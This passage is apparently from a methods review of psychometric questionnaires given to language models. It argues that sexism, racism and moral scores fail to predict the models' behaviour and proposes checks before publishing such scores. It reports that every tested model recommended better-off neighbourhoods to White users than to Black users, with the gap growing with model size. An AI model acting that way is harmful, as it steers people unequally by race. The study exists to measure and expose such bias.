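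The averages also combine different problems. On the racism questionnaire, Gemma 3 1B kept all of its answers when the punctuation changed and none when the options were reversed, as would happen if it always chose the first option or always chose the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 62 per cent of its answers to the moral questionnaire when the options were reversed but only 67 per cent when the punctuation changed, so most of its changes may be random variation between runs. Repeating the original prompt unchanged would have separated random variation from the effects of changing the prompt. Counting only identical answers also treats a move from "slightly agree" to "moderately agree" the same as a move from one end of the scale to the other.

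Scores on the different questionnaires correlated roughly as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (0.47), those that scored higher on valuing authority tended to score higher on protective sexism (0.43), and those that scored higher on valuing fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). But with 17 models, the 95 per cent interval for 0.47 runs from about zero to 0.78. Safety training that teaches a model to reject offensive statements could also produce the correlation between sexism and racism by lowering both scores, without any deeper connection between them.

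### Do the scores predict behaviour?

Jung and colleagues then gave 16 of the models realistic tasks. To test for sexism, they had the models write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with matching ages and occupations, and counted the stereotyped words. To test for racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who described themselves as Black or white. To test morality, they had the models give advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the moral concern at stake.

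Questionnaire scores did not predict behaviour. The correlations were weakly to strongly negative for sexism and racism, and negative or weakly positive for the moral concerns. People who score high on the sexism questionnaire, however, tend to judge female job applicants more harshly. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

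The racism result is the most worrying. Every model recommended better-off neighbourhoods to White users than to Black users, though the gap was almost zero for the smallest, Gemma 3 1B. In the Qwen 2.5 family the gap grew with model size, from 0.86 for the 7B version to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 for the larger ones, yet larger models tended to have lower racism scores on the questionnaire. Part of the increase may arise because larger models contain more information about which neighbourhoods are poor, and a model needs that information to direct Black users to them. Even so, a developer who relied on the questionnaire would have judged the larger models safer when their recommendations were more unequal.

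The other two tasks are weaker tests. The list of stereotypically female words for the reference letters includes "him" and "her" but not "his", so a letter that praises "her work" scores one more female word than a letter that praises "his work", whatever the model's attitude to women. In the advice task, all 16 models sided with authority in between 23 and 34 per cent of the relevant dilemmas, which leaves little variation for a questionnaire to predict. A study of 16 models also has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.65 or more, so it could easily miss a modest positive relationship.

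Other evidence suggests that any such relationship is weak. Didenko and colleagues cite correlations below 0.3 between models' stated values and their choices in a donation task. They also describe a study in which a model's answers to a values questionnaire had a median correlation of 0.04 with the values in its free-text responses to everyday situations. Because those responses are text rather than actions, an agent that can use tools provides a more direct test.

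*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts conflicts between values into 4,335 tasks for AI agents. For example, an agent checking the firm's accounts might find Tom's claim and have to choose between loyalty to a colleague and honesty, although its instructions mention neither. Psychologists reviewed every task, and a language model scored what the agent did against a rubric for each value. Dong and colleagues also gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions, and report strikingly different value profiles in the two formats. The formats differ in several ways, because the agent tasks hide the conflict, take many steps and need a rater, but the comparison does show that a multiple-choice profile is a poor substitute for observing an agent.

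The agents' behaviour also depended on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. When Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses, a model's score for the same value varied by more than one point in 74 per cent of cases and by more than two in 26 per cent. GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.08 in a basic harness to 8.48 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. No questionnaire given to the model alone could predict both results. Studies testing whether a questionnaire score predicts behaviour therefore need to name the harness, and preferably use several.

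### Checks before publishing a score

Researchers who compute a score from probabilities should report the total probability the model gives to the answer options before these are rescaled to sum to 1. They should also reword each item, reverse the order of the options, and include statements with the opposite meaning. If a model scores 5.05 on the item about breaking rules and its view is consistent, it should score about 3 on "It is wrong to break a rule just because that does more good overall". A score of about 5 on both would mean that the model tends to agree with whatever it reads.

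The researchers should also put the same items to the model as open questions and have raters score its agreement. These scores should correlate with the label probabilities across items. If the correlation is near the 0.04 that Didenko and colleagues describe, the researchers cannot treat the probabilities as evidence of what the model says in ordinary use.

When a study uses rater scores, several people need to score a sample of texts from every model in the comparison, and the study should report how well they agree on each value. If a language model does the main scoring, it should agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. Raters should not see the model's name, its numerical answer or any framework label. Some of the texts should be mismatched controls, such as an answer that begins "I strongly agree" and then argues against the statement, to test whether raters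 are scoring the argument or just the opening words.

Researchers need to test both kinds of score against behaviour, and to write down the task and the expected result before collecting data. Comparing models takes a large sample. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 models, and many available models are closely related; two of the twenty in the study by Didenko and colleagues gave identical answers throughout. An easier approach is to steer one model until its questionnaire score changes, then check whether its behaviour changes too. If a model's agreement with the statement about breaking rules falls from 5 to 2, it should become less willing to overlook Tom's claim for the sake of a better outcome. If its behaviour stays the same, the researchers can still publish the score, but only as a description of how the model answers that questionnaire.
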